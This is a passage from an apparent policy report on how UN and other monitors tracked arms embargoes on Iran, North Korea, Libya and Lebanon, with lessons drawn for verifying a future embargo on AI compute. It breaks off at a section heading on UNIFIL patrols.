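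After that, the IAEA relied heavily on commercial satellite images. In February 2026 it saw vehicles regularly coming and going at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency asked to visit, and Iran refused. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the agency did not know exactly where it was, because it had cancelled its first visit when the bombing began in June 2025. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and verification stopped once more.

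*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, June 2026) lists 22 declared nuclear facilities in Iran, 13 of which were unaffected by the strikes of June 2025. In the months before the report, inspectors entered only one site, the Bushehr nuclear power plant. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Bushehr was again the only place they inspected in the quarter before the board's November meeting. Grossi wrote that November that the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use.

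### Two broken records

According to the IAEA, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of this and estimated the remaining 8 kg, less than 2% of the total. Since then it has been unable to say anything about the stock's size, composition or location.

If inspectors return, they will at least have a figure for the uranium stock to compare with whatever Iran shows them. France's UN ambassador, quoted in Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, considered the stock sufficient for about ten nuclear devices, or roughly 44 kg each. If Iran presented 395 kg and said that bombing had destroyed or buried the rest, the missing amount would be enough for one device. Inspectors could sample the rubble but might never learn whether the uranium was still there or had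 left by truck, just as nobody could account for Iraq's last 29 bombs. The satellite images of vehicles at Isfahan do not help much because they cannot show what the vehicles carried.

The centrifuge count is worse because it has no reliable recent figure to start from. Iran had been making centrifuges without monitoring for more than four years when the bombing began. If it now showed inspectors 15,000 machines, they could count them all and still not know whether its workshops had made 15,000 or 17,000. The two gaps also make each other more serious. Uranium enriched to 60% has already been through most of the work needed to reach weapons grade (about 90%), so a small plant with a few hidden centrifuges could finish enriching it.

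A gap in chip delivery records would leave verifiers with a similar problem, but it would become less serious over time. Hidden AI chips fall further behind newer ones every year, while uranium enriched in 2025 will be just as useful in 2045.

The fate of the uranium and the centrifuges is still unknown. In Iraq, investigators eventually had captured archives and officials in custody, but nothing comparable exists for Iran. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials have said Iran no longer enriches uranium because of the damage to its plants, but nobody has been able to check. The US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that American intelligence also has gaps.

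### Who caused the breakdown

Western governments blame Iran for the loss of access. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement to the IAEA's board, argues that Iran had left serious questions unanswered for more than six years before June 2025, and that the board then gave Iran time by repeatedly putting off a report to the Security Council. The IAEA holds that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The United States has dismissed Iran's security concerns by pointing to Ukraine, where inspectors have worked throughout the war.

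Iran says the attacks ended the inspections. The Iranian state outlet PressTV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that Reza Najafi, Iran's envoy to the IAEA, argued that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect. Iran claims it has no duty to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it, and accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *غروسي* that Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, suspected the IAEA wanted to see the damaged plants to assess how well American weapons had worked. China likewise names US strikes and economic pressure as the main causes of the crisis.

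The chronology supports each side on a different point. Iran's own decisions in 2021 and 2022 ended the centrifuge record, long before the strikes but after the United States had abandoned the deal. The uranium record was intact until the strikes. On the first day of the attacks, Grossi reminded the board that IAEA member states regard armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as a violation of the UN Charter. The agency accepts that the strikes created an unprecedented situation.

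The strikes do less to explain why access remained closed. Contamination and unexploded bombs could justify a delay at a damaged plant, but not at most of the 13 facilities that the first attacks had spared. By November 2026, Iran's main objections were no longer practical. Grossi said Iran now made the inspectors' return depend on a wider political agreement, and Gharibabadi ruled out access until the war had ended for good.

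Still, a state that expects to be bombed has a reason to hide its uranium whether or not it plans to build a weapon, because an inspector's report of its location could help an air force target it. Iran's refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a secret weapons programme than it would be in peacetime. A government asked to declare its largest data centers to a hostile power could likewise fear that the declaration would be used to bomb them.

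### Sanctions without monitors

Resolution 2231 was meant to prevent a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. A party to the deal could notify the Council that another party was seriously failing to keep it. The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this "snapback" mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions the Council had adopted between 2006 and 2010 returned on 28 September.

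Russia and China reject the snapback as legally and procedurally invalid, and they point to Resolution 2231's expiry date. Under paragraph 8, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), all the resolution's provisions end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption day. Paragraph 9, however, cancels that expiry if the old sanctions have already returned. The dispute therefore depends on whether the three European governments validly triggered the snapback in August 2025. Iran sides with Russia and China, and on 2 December 2026 it told the UN Secretary-General that he no longer had any mandate to report on the resolution, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

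The snapback restored the ban, along with a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to monitor it, but neither body has functioned. A year later, the committee had still not met. It had no chair because Council members had not agreed on who should chair their subsidiary bodies in 2026, as The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) explains. The panel had no members because appointments require consensus and, according to diplomats, China and Russia had rejected eight candidates put forward by the UN Secretariat in April.

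On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the extension. The veto ended the mandate of the panel, which had never started work. It did not lift the sanctions, which Western governments regard as binding on every UN member. The drafters had protected the ban from a veto, but not the panel that was to check compliance with it.

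The IAEA is now the main independent source on Iran's nuclear programme, but it has had little access and does not investigate breaches of the arms embargo. Earlier in September its board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The Council had been unable to agree on a chair. After the veto, France said it would look for other ways to ensure that states apply the sanctions. The Greek news site Enikos, in *ΟΗΑ*, mentions one possibility, the model that governments adopted after the panel on North Korea ended.

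## North Korea: an embargo whose monitors were abolished by a veto

The UN panel on North Korea looked for breaches of the embargo from 2009 to 2024 and found many, whereas the panel revived for Iran in 2025 never had any members. Russia, which had begun to import North Korean ammunition, then vetoed the North Korea panel's renewal. Eleven governments have since set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT).

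### Ten resolutions and eight experts

The Security Council adopted resolution 1718 in October 2006, a few days after North Korea's first nuclear test. The resolution ordered the country to abandon its nuclear and ballistic missile programmes and banned trade with it in heavy weapons, such as tanks, warships and missiles. MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) counts ten sanctions resolutions between 2006 and 2017, when North Korea conducted six nuclear tests and more than 120 ballistic missile launches. The later resolutions extended the ban to all arms in both directions, prohibited military training, capped fuel imports and required other countries to send North Korean workers home by 2019. In March 2024 the chair of the UN 1718 Committee (2024), which oversees the embargo, called these sanctions, which have no expiry date,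 the most comprehensive the UN had in place.

The Council added the panel of experts in 2009, after the second nuclear test. The panel eventually had eight members, who specialized in fields such as missiles, customs, finance and shipping. The UN Secretary-General appointed them in consultation with the committee. The panel published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024.

The UN Panel of Experts could not inspect anything in North Korea, and the IAEA has had no inspectors there since 2009. The panel relied on satellite images, ship movements, company records, wreckage and whatever information governments chose to share. China and Russia are North Korea's neighbours and main trading partners, so they hold many of the port and customs records that would prove or disprove a breach. Much of the evidence on fuel came from the United States and its allies, who had to observe the trade from a distance.

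The experts included nationals of China, Russia and the United States, and they had to agree on what they published. This made their findings hard to dismiss as the opinion of one side. It may also explain some vague wording. NK News' *North Korea may have exceeded its yearly fuel cap* describes a 2020 report in which the panel alleged large-scale fuel smuggling but did not name the countries the fuel came from.

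### Estimating fuel imports from tanker visits

Resolution 2397 of December 2017 allows North Korea to import up to 500,000 barrels of refined petroleum, such as petrol and diesel, each calendar year. Supplier states must report their deliveries to the committee, which publishes the totals. Although the cap is a single number, it is hard to check because the published total includes only what suppliers choose to report. The total for 2021 was just over 38,000 barrels, according to NK News, or about 8% of the cap.

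To find out about the rest, the panel relied on estimates that groups of states submitted to it. They reached them roughly as follows:

1. Satellite images show a tanker at a North Korean oil terminal, often in the western port of Nampo. Analysts count each visit as a delivery.
2. They look up the tanker's listed capacity.
3. They assume how full it was, often 90%, because the images do not show what is in the tanks.
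4. They add up the cargoes and compare the sum with the cap and with the reported total.

Tracking signals help show where the fuel came from. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio. A tanker that stops broadcasting for several days may be transferring its cargo at sea to a North Korean ship, which the Council has forbidden. A gap proves little by itself, since transmitters can fail, but it becomes much stronger evidence if a satellite image shows the two ships side by side, or the North Korean one unloading at Nampo soon afterwards. Smugglers adapted by broadcasting false positions, moving cargo through a chain of ships and changing their meeting places. By early 2023, the UN Panel of Experts was reporting that foreign tankers delivered fuel to North Korean ones inside North Korea's exclusive economic zone. North Korea also converted cargo ships to carry fuel, which a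 count of tankers would miss.

Estimates of how much oil the tankers delivered depend heavily on how full they are assumed to have been. In an early submission described by Newstalk ZB, the United States listed 89 deliveries between January and the end of May. These would have brought in nearly 1.4 million barrels if the tankers were about 90% full, and slightly more than the annual cap even if they were only one-third full. For the first ten months of 2019, The Korea Times (2020) reports US figures of almost three times the cap if the tankers were one-third full and almost eight times if they were full. In the first nine months of 2020 there were at least 121 shipments, and Daily Sabah (2021) reports that the panel again put the total at several times the cap.

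The evidence that North Korea exceeded the cap in 2021 was much weaker. Global Trade Review's *North Korea oil imports slump but illicit shipments widespread, UN says* attributes a steep fall in deliveries mainly to North Korea's measures against Covid-19. Ten states had identified 18 deliveries, which came to 323,000 barrels if the ships were 90% full, well under the cap of 500,000. They reached 526,000 only by counting ships that were still waiting to unload, and even that figure drops to about 497,000 if the average load was 85%. Fifty states eventually maintained that North Korea had exceeded the cap that year. The images made it fairly clear that imports were far above the reported 38,000 barrels, but not that they had passed 500,000.

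Imports then recovered. For January to August 2022, 52 states identified 45 deliveries, and Global Trade Review's *North Korea scaling up vessel acquisition to dodge fuel import cap* gives the panel's total as nearly 800,000 barrels. In 2023 one state counted 46 deliveries by 1 May and put them at 781,497 barrels, but this estimate is less precise than it looks because it assumed every tanker was 90% full. NK News' *North Korea breached oil import cap, smuggling up to 1.5M barrels* (2024) describes an assessment by 55 states that counted 87 deliveries and up to 1.5 million barrels by mid-September. On these figures, North Korea would have kept to the cap only if the tankers were less than about 30% full on average.

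China and Russia rejected the estimates year after year. In 2020, according to The Korea Times (2020), they called them "assumptions and estimations" and said there was insufficient evidence that North Korea had reached the ceiling. They were right that the tankers' load was an assumption, and this was a good objection for 2021. But in 2019, North Korea would have stayed under the ceiling only if the smugglers' tankers had been seven-eighths empty, which is implausible. China and Russia could also have replaced some of the assumptions with records from their own ports.

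The argument mattered because every state must stop deliveries for the rest of the year once North Korea has reached the cap. The committee decides by consensus, so it could not declare the cap reached while China and Russia disagreed. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), an analysis of the final report, notes that the two countries blocked the action the 55 states had called for.

A remote estimate of the computing done in a data center has a similar weakness, because outsiders can estimate the site's capacity but have to guess how much of the time its chips are busy. Such an estimate can establish that a state went far over a limit, but not whether it went slightly over. A government that wants to protect the accused state can always challenge the estimate because it relies on that guess.

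### The veto of March 2024

By early 2024 the panel was investigating Russia, a permanent member of the Council. In September 2023 North Korea had started to supply Russia with ammunition for its war in Ukraine, and the panel's final report, dated 7 March 2024, covered these transfers and the Russian ships involved. Three weeks later, thirteen Council members voted to extend the panel's mandate for another year, China abstained and Russia vetoed the extension.

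Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that the sanctions no longer fitted the situation on the Korean peninsula and that the panel had come to repeat biased Western information. Russia had wanted the Council to review the sanctions themselves regularly, which would have given it a chance to end them. According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), Russia and China have both argued for easing the sanctions because of their effect on ordinary North Koreans, and both accuse the United States of offering too little to bring North Korea back to talks.

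The members of the MSMT believe that Russia wanted to prevent scrutiny of its own arms imports. They are hardly neutral, but the timing supports their view. Russia had allowed the mandate to be renewed every year through 2023, although it had disputed the panel's fuel figures for years. It changed its position after it was suspected of importing arms from North Korea.

The panel continued until its mandate expired on 30 April. In its last month, three of its experts travelled to Ukraine to examine a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January. They identified it as a North Korean Hwasong-11, which Russia could not have obtained without breaching the embargo. On 2 May, the United States announced that Russia had also been shipping fuel to North Korea. Holland (2024), in *Russia Shipping Oil to North Korea Above UN Mandated Levels*, quotes a US official who put March deliveries alone at more than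 165,000 barrels, a third of the annual cap.

The sanctions on North Korea stayed in force after the veto, as those on Iran did when Russia and China vetoed the Iran panel in 2026. The North Korea sanctions committee also survived, but in August 2026 neither it nor the Iran committee had a chair.

### Eleven states outside the UN

Eleven countries founded the MSMT by a joint statement in October 2024: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The MSMT has no mandate from the Security Council, but the UN resolutions still bind every UN member state, and governments can publish evidence of a breach without anyone's permission. Its reports draw on intelligence from the member governments and on research by companies, journalists and private organizations. It had published three reports by the autumn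 of 2026.

The first report, in May 2025, was about arms. One of the eleven states, unnamed in the report, estimated that Russian ships had carried up to 9 million artillery shells and rockets from North Korea between January and mid-December 2024. According to the report, North Korea also sent at least 100 ballistic missiles that year and more than 11,000 soldiers. In return, Russia reportedly supplied air defence systems, jamming equipment and data that helped North Korea make its missiles more accurate.

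The figure for ammunition is uncertain. The Open Source Centre, a research group, put deliveries at 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025. Even its upper estimate is about a third lower than the first figure, although it covers eight more months. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the Centre's covers only the most common calibres. Satellite images can also show containers on a quay but not what is inside them.

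Other parts of the report rest on firmer evidence. Conflict Armament Research, a British organization that traces weapons, examined missile wreckage in Ukraine and found Korean characters on some of the parts. One part was marked 113, which probably stands for 2024 in the North Korean calendar. If so, the missile was only months old when Russia fired it. The investigators also found recently made foreign components, which North Korea seems to have bought through distributors in third countries. North Korea could still get modern electronics for its missiles after years under the strictest UN embargo. In April 2025, both governments acknowledged that North Korean soldiers had gone to Russia.

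In October 2025 the MSMT reported that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $1.65 billion between January and September of that year, including $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The previous year's total was $1.2 billion. By January 2026 the United States put the total for 2025 at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). (DPRK abbreviates North Korea's official name.) The MSMT report also described how North Korean programmers get jobs with foreign companies. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) describes it as one of the most comprehensive accounts of the country's cyber operations and notes that the team used intelligence from private firms as well as governments.

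The third report, MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), estimates that North Korea earned between $450 million and $800 million in 2025 from workers abroad. It places them in at least 17 countries, with 20,000 to 70,000 in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, where some assemble military drones. According to the report, Russia gives many of them student visas to disguise them as students. The worldwide estimate is 35,600 to 101,280 workers. The upper figure is nearly three times the lower, so it would be difficult to tell from these numbers whether a host country had sent a few thousand workers home.

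### What the new team can and cannot replace

North Korea denies that the MSMT has any right to investigate it. TRT World's *N Korea slams monitoring group's report on its military cooperation with Russia* says that it called the team a "bogus group" after the first report. After the third, it argued that its treaties with other countries entitled it to send workers there and that no third party could interfere, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026). This argument is legally weak because Article 103 of the UN Charter puts Council decisions above such treaties, whoever points out the breach. North Korea also rejects the resolutions themselves and would presumably object to any monitor.

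A more serious problem is that the team's eleven members are the United States and ten of its allies or close partners, and most support Ukraine against Russia. They choose what to publish, and outsiders often cannot check it because the reports attribute so much to an unnamed "participating state". Security Council Report finds that some Council members see the team as having less authority than a body with a UN mandate. It suggests that the team admit more countries and explain better how it works.

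The MSMT has taken some steps to be fair. Before it published the third report, it notified 35 countries, and it printed their replies where these contained new information. This gives an accused government a chance to correct a false alarm, a chance UN panels have not always given the companies they named. The team can also accuse Russia directly, without needing a Russian expert to agree to the wording. But the old panel's findings were so hard to dismiss because Russian and Chinese experts had agreed to them, and the MSMT has no way to get that agreement.

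Coverage has also become thinner. The panel reported twice a year on the whole embargo, while the MSMT took almost two years to publish three reports, each on a single subject. The first report covered fuel imports in two paragraphs, citing an estimate from the Open Source Centre and the BBC. They used satellite images to count 43 visits by North Korean tankers to a Russian oil terminal between March and October 2024, and estimated that the ships took on more than a million barrels, compared with an official total of about 300,000 for the whole year. Journalists and researchers could still detect a large breach after the panel ended, but no official body is now responsible for repeating the count every year.

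The team's findings have consequences in the countries that accept them. In October 2026 the United States, Australia and the EU imposed new sanctions that built on its reports, according to News' *EU, US, allies urges North Korea to abandon nuclear, missile programs* (2026). The EU's list includes the operator of a tanker that carried Russian fuel to North Korea, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets alleged North Korea-Russia arms trade in expanded sanctions crackdown*. Unlike a UN listing, the EU's freeze on the operator's assets binds only people and firms under EU jurisdiction. The eleven governments regard the MSMT as second best, and in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)* they ask the Council to restore the panel as it was.

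### Detection without compliance

Monitors found breaches of nearly every part of this embargo, often within months and without entering North Korea, but they had much less influence on what happened next. The panel concluded that fuel imports had exceeded the cap every year from 2018. Imports clearly fell only in 2021, when North Korea closed its own borders. Most of the North Korean workers who should have gone home by 2019 are in China and Russia, which both voted for that rule. In April 2026 the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, put the country's arsenal at "a few dozen" nuclear warheads and said it was probably building another enrichment plant.

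Better evidence would probably have changed little. The main suppliers already knew about the trade, and as permanent members they could stop the Council from acting on it. North Korea faced few new penalties for being caught as long as China and Russia kept trading with it. In October 2026, North Korea responded to the latest round of sanctions by declaring that pressure would not affect its status as a nuclear power, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

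The embargo may still have made the weapons programme slower and more expensive. North Korea had to buy extra tankers, move fuel between ships at sea and pay middlemen for parts that other countries order directly. Nobody has a reliable estimate of what this cost, or of how many warheads the country would have had without the embargo.

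## Libya: suppliers that broke the embargo and ships that refused inspection

Foreign governments have armed both sides in Libya for years, and some have announced their military cooperation. The Security Council still has a panel of experts on Libya, whereas a veto ended the one on North Korea. For almost ten years, the Council also allowed foreign navies to search ships bound for Libya. Operation IRINI, the EU's naval mission in the Mediterranean, searched ships from 2020 until the authorization lapsed in May 2026, and seized three cargoes.

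### The embargo and the power to search ships

In February 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces attacked protesters, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1970, which banned arms transfers to and from Libya. The Council added the panel a month later. Gaddafi fell that year, but the embargo stayed in force through the civil wars that followed. Libya now has two rival governments. The UN recognizes the one in Tripoli, which Turkey supports, while General Khalifa Haftar's forces control the east with help from the United Arab Emirates, among others. The embargo applies to both sides, though the Council allows some exceptions and its sanctions committee can approve others.

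On the high seas, normally only a ship's flag state has jurisdiction over it. Resolution 2292 of 2016 allowed other states to stop and inspect a ship off the Libyan coast if they had reasonable grounds to believe that it was carrying arms to or from Libya, and to seize any arms they found. Before boarding, they had to make "good faith efforts" to obtain the flag state's consent. The resolution called on flag states to cooperate but did not specify what should happen if one refused.

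### What the panel could prove

Reporting on the period from October 2019 to January 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) called the embargo "totally ineffective". According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Report*, the panel thought the main difficulty was that states backing one of the warring parties controlled the whole supply chain. A private smuggler has to deal with exporters, shippers and banks, any of which may expose him. A government that loads its own aircraft at its own base avoids most of them, so outside evidence often appears only when the weapons reach Libya. Turkey defended its deliveries as lawful cooperation with the recognized government. The Emirates denied arming Haftar, and Russia denied responsibility for the Wagner mercenaries who fought for him.

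Five years later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported little improvement. Its final report, *التقرير النهائي لفريق الخبراء المنشأ عملا بالقرار 1973 (2011) بشأن ليبيا* (March 2026), describes the embargo as mostly symbolic and documents 15 cases of arms transfers and three of military training. The panel identified seven fast naval boats that reached Benghazi between September 2024 and June 2025, and the report lists each one's builder, identification number, cargo ship and arrival date. It attributes these deliveries to a network run by a Jordanian citizen living in the Emirates.

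The evidence on aircraft is more limited. Five states made 124 military cargo flights to Libya, and the panel asked each what was on board. Two replied that they had carried nothing the embargo covers, one said it was supplying its military advisers, and two did not answer. Outsiders could follow the flights but not see the cargo, as with the tankers at North Korean ports.

The panel observed Turkish warships in the port of Khoms, east of Tripoli. Turkey said they were there to protect its advisers and trainers. The panel rejected this explanation because two and sometimes three ships were always in port, relieving each other every two to four weeks, and it found Turkey in breach. In 2025 the Council weakened the embargo by allowing military ships and aircraft to enter Libya temporarily for certain approved purposes. The panel believes this encouraged states to use military transport, because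 such deliveries were less likely to count as breaches.

### When the flag state refuses

IRINI first hails a ship, or questions it by radio. If the master agrees, sailors may make a short visit. An inspection is a search of a suspect ship under the Council's authority. Libya Update's *EU Operation IRINI monitors 25 suspect flights to Libya in February* gives the totals for early 2023, and EUNAVFOR MED IRINI (2026), the operation's activity report, gives those for May 2026.

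| Since March 2020 | By February 2023 | By May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ships hailed | 8,647 | 24,007 |
| Ships visited with the master's consent | 434 | 800 |
| Ships inspected | 25 | 33 |
| Cargoes seized | 3 | 3 |
| Suspect flights investigated | 1,131 | 2,747 |

IRINI hailed more than 15,000 ships in those three years, but inspected only eight and seized nothing. The panel's findings suggest that weapons shipments by sea had not fallen.

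By February 2023 Turkey had refused nine inspections, and no other flag state had refused any. If the counts of refused and completed inspections don't overlap, Turkey blocked about a quarter of the searches that IRINI attempted. Turkey refused a tenth inspection, of the cargo ship Kosovak, on 29 March, according to Libya Update's *Operation IRINI investigates 311 merchant ships and 15 flights in March*.

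The EU and Turkey had set out their legal arguments in November 2020, when a German frigate serving in IRINI stopped the Turkish-flagged Roseline A. IRINI gave Turkey four hours' notice, added an hour at the request of a Turkish embassy, and boarded when it heard nothing more. Turkey then refused consent, and the team stopped its search, having found no weapons by then. The EU argued that it had made the good-faith effort the resolution required. Turkey argued that nobody may board a merchant ship on the high seas without the flag state's consent, and that the resolutions on Libya had not removed this requirement.

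Turkey's reading, that an inspection requires the flag state's consent, makes the resolution almost pointless, because a navy with that consent hardly needs the Council's permission. The wording favours the EU's reading, since it requires only an effort to get consent. But once Turkey refused, the EU did not act on its own reading, which would have meant searching a NATO member's ship by force. In practice, a flag state could prevent an inspection by objecting, and risked one only if it stayed silent. The Maritime Executive's *EU Commences Mediterranean Dark Fleet Stop and Search Operations* notes that Turkey invariably refused when its ships were carrying arms to the side it supported.

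### The Aya 1

In July 2025 IRINI searched the Aya 1, which was carrying banned goods from the United Arab Emirates to Benghazi, and then let it go. According to Il Foglio's *A UN report exposes the failures of Operation IRINI on arms trafficking* (2026), IRINI was acting on a tip from US intelligence, and the ship's declared cargo was cosmetics, cigarettes and electronics. Sailors opened six of its 332 containers and found 12 military vehicles.

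The ship was sent on to a Greek port, where nobody searched it any further. Libya's defence ministry in Tripoli claimed 154 vehicles on board as its own and produced a certificate signed by the prime minister. On 1 August IRINI released the ship on condition that it unload in Tripoli instead of Benghazi, but it went to Misrata and Benghazi. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya later established that the ship had delivered at least 240 vehicles covered by the embargo, 86 of them armoured and not on the certificate. Of these, 26 went to an armed group that the panel had already accused of abuses at a detention centre.

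An EU spokesperson told Il Foglio that the release was in line with the embargo's exemptions. The panel found that nobody had approved an exemption and that the ministry had applied for one only on 29 July, when the ship was already in Greece. It also judged the certificate invalid because Libya had not registered one of the signatories with the sanctions committee. IRINI could have checked both points with the committee before it released the ship.

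Six containers are also a very small sample. A random check of six is likely to find vehicles that fill a large part of a ship. But if smugglers had packed their goods into three of 332 containers, the same check would have had about a 5% chance of finding any. Inspectors looking for AI chips would need to open many more containers or know which ones to open.

### Sea, air and land

The Council authorized searches of ships only. IRINI has monitored 25 airports and landing strips as well as 16 ports, but it has no power to stop cargo planes and does not patrol Libya's land borders. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya found that cargo flights to military bases in eastern Libya had at least doubled in the year to October 2025, with the route from the Emirates standing out. More than 2,500 Toyota pickup trucks also arrived in Benghazi in 2025. The panel traced them to Kufra, in the far south-east,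 where armed groups fitted them with weapons, partly to send them on to Sudan. A draft of the panel's report seen by Alwasat calls Kufra a hub for moving weapons and mercenaries south. The embargo also bans exports, so this trade breaches it a second time.

In 2020 this uneven coverage put more pressure on Tripoli, whose main supplier, Turkey, sent much of its help by sea, than on Haftar, who received a great deal by air. It could also distort the evidence, because a side that uses the best-watched route will appear more often in the reports. Turkey refused the inspections, however, so the actual effect on Tripoli was smaller than the design suggests. The sea patrols also affected Haftar's side. One of the cargoes intercepted in 2022 consisted of armoured vehicles for Benghazi, as did part of the load of the Aya 1. Il Foglio suspects that the handling of the Aya 1 was biased in Haftar's favour.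 It says, based on its own reporting, that Greece wanted the ship released because it feared that Haftar's side would retaliate by letting more migrants leave for Crete.

The two Libyan sides have also made the question harder to answer. According to the panel, since 2022 they have bought some equipment together, through businessmen in the Emirates, and the Aya 1 was part of this arrangement. A foreign supplier can therefore arm one side without offending the other.

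The gap in air coverage would matter even more for a compute embargo. A server with eight H100 chips weighs about 170 kg in its packaging, so a plane that can lift 40 tonnes could carry about 235 servers, or nearly 1,900 chips. Six flights could deliver 10,000 chips, which would be enough to exceed a limit of 10^26 FLOP in under ten months.

### How the authority lapsed

The Council renewed the inspection authority unanimously every year until 2022, when Russia began to abstain. In May and November 2025 the Council renewed it for only six months at a time, and both China and Russia abstained. They said IRINI was ineffective and lacked transparency, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The last renewal, resolution 2804, passed on 25 November 2025 with 13 votes in favour, according to UN Press' *Adopting resolution 2804 (2025), Security Council Renews Permission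 to Inspect Vessels* (2025).

The UN mandate expired on 25 May 2026 without a veto, because France and Greece, which draft these resolutions, did not propose another renewal. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) gives Libya's opposition as one apparent reason. Libya Security Monitor's *Operation IRINI continues after UN mandate expires without extension request from EU* (2026) points to another reason, that the EU had been discussing how to free the operation from any UN mandate so that Russia could not interfere with it and it could act against tankers carrying Russian oil in breach of Western sanctions.

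The EU has since extended IRINI to March 2029 and added those tankers to its tasks, as Naval News' *EU Renews Operation IRINI to 2029, Targets Russian Shadow Fleet* (2026) reports. The operation still says it will help implement the Libyan embargo. EUNAVFOR MED IRINI reported that in July 2026 it hailed 441 ships, visited 13 and monitored 64 suspect flights, but it listed no inspections for arms. On 13 November it boarded the Midag, a tanker suspected of carrying Russian oil, and confirmed that the ship was flying a false flag. Mediafax's *Forțele UE au urcat la bordul unei nave-cisternă rusești* (2026) quotes the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, citing Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as the legal basis. That article lets a warship check a vessel whose nationality is in doubt, but IRINI can now search a properly registered ship for weapons only if the flag state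 agrees.

### The cost of being caught

The panel's mandate runs until August 2027. *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (Lester, 2026) lists five states that the panel found in breach in its latest report: Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Turkey. The Emirates are not on that list, although the panel traced the Aya 1 and many of the cargo flights to them. One possible reason is that the panel records a breach only when it can show that arms or military help arrived, and a state can avoid responsibility for what private companies ship from its ports.

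The panel recommended that the committee consider sanctions on the people, companies and ships involved. Sanctions are a real threat to a trader, who needs banks and business partners abroad. Il Foglio reports that the owner of the Aya 1, who denies all the accusations, had been working with an Italian company on plans for a refinery. Governments have had much less reason to fear sanctions. The UN has sanctioned only two states for violating an embargo on someone else, and neither was a supplier of Libya.

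Some of the accused states also help to run the embargo. An Italian admiral commanded IRINI when it stopped the Aya 1, and one of the frigates that took part was Italian. Pakistan, as a member of the Security Council, sat on the committee that discussed the panel's report on 24 March 2026. Three weeks later it voted with the rest of the Council to extend the panel's mandate.

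## Lebanon and Yemen: ceasefire missions that depended on consent

The UN kept people on the ground in Lebanon and Yemen for years, close to where banned weapons were arriving or in storage, whereas outsiders mostly watched Libya from ships and satellites. These missions needed local cooperation for almost everything they did. While they were there, Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen built up large stocks of missiles and drones with Iranian help. Anyone designing a compute embargo needs to know whether the missions did their job badly or never had the powers to do it, because a reluctant state is more likely to accept weak inspectors than strong ones.

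### What resolution 1701 asked of UNIFIL

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1701 (2006)* was meant to end a month of war between Israel and Hezbollah, a Lebanese party with its own army. It called for a zone in southern Lebanon, between the Blue Line and the Litani River, where only the Lebanese government and the UN could have armed personnel or weapons. The UN drew the Blue Line in 2000 to confirm that Israeli troops had left Lebanon. The Litani reaches the sea about 30 km north of the border.

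UNIFIL, the UN force in the south, had been there since 1978. The resolution allowed it up to 15,000 troops, but the Lebanese army was to clear the zone, with UNIFIL assisting. Lebanon was also to keep any arms it had not authorized from crossing its borders, and UNIFIL would help with this only if the government asked. The government asked for help at sea but not on the land border with Syria, the main route for Iranian weapons.

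The resolution also ordered all states to prevent arms sales to anyone in Lebanon unless the government or UNIFIL had approved them. It created no sanctions committee or panel of experts for this embargo. The Council relies on regular reports from the UN Secretary-General, which draw heavily on what UNIFIL observes.

One paragraph goes further and authorizes UNIFIL to take "all necessary action", within its capabilities, to ensure that nobody uses its area of operations for hostile activities. Read alone, that wording could cover a forced search for weapons, but UNIFIL reads its mandate more narrowly. "My mandate is not to disarm Hezbollah," its commander, Major General Diodato Abagnara, told the Associated Press, according to Naharnet's *UNIFIL preparing to leave south Lebanon with still no plan* (2026). He said his task was to help the Lebanese army take control of the south.

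### Private property and blocked patrols

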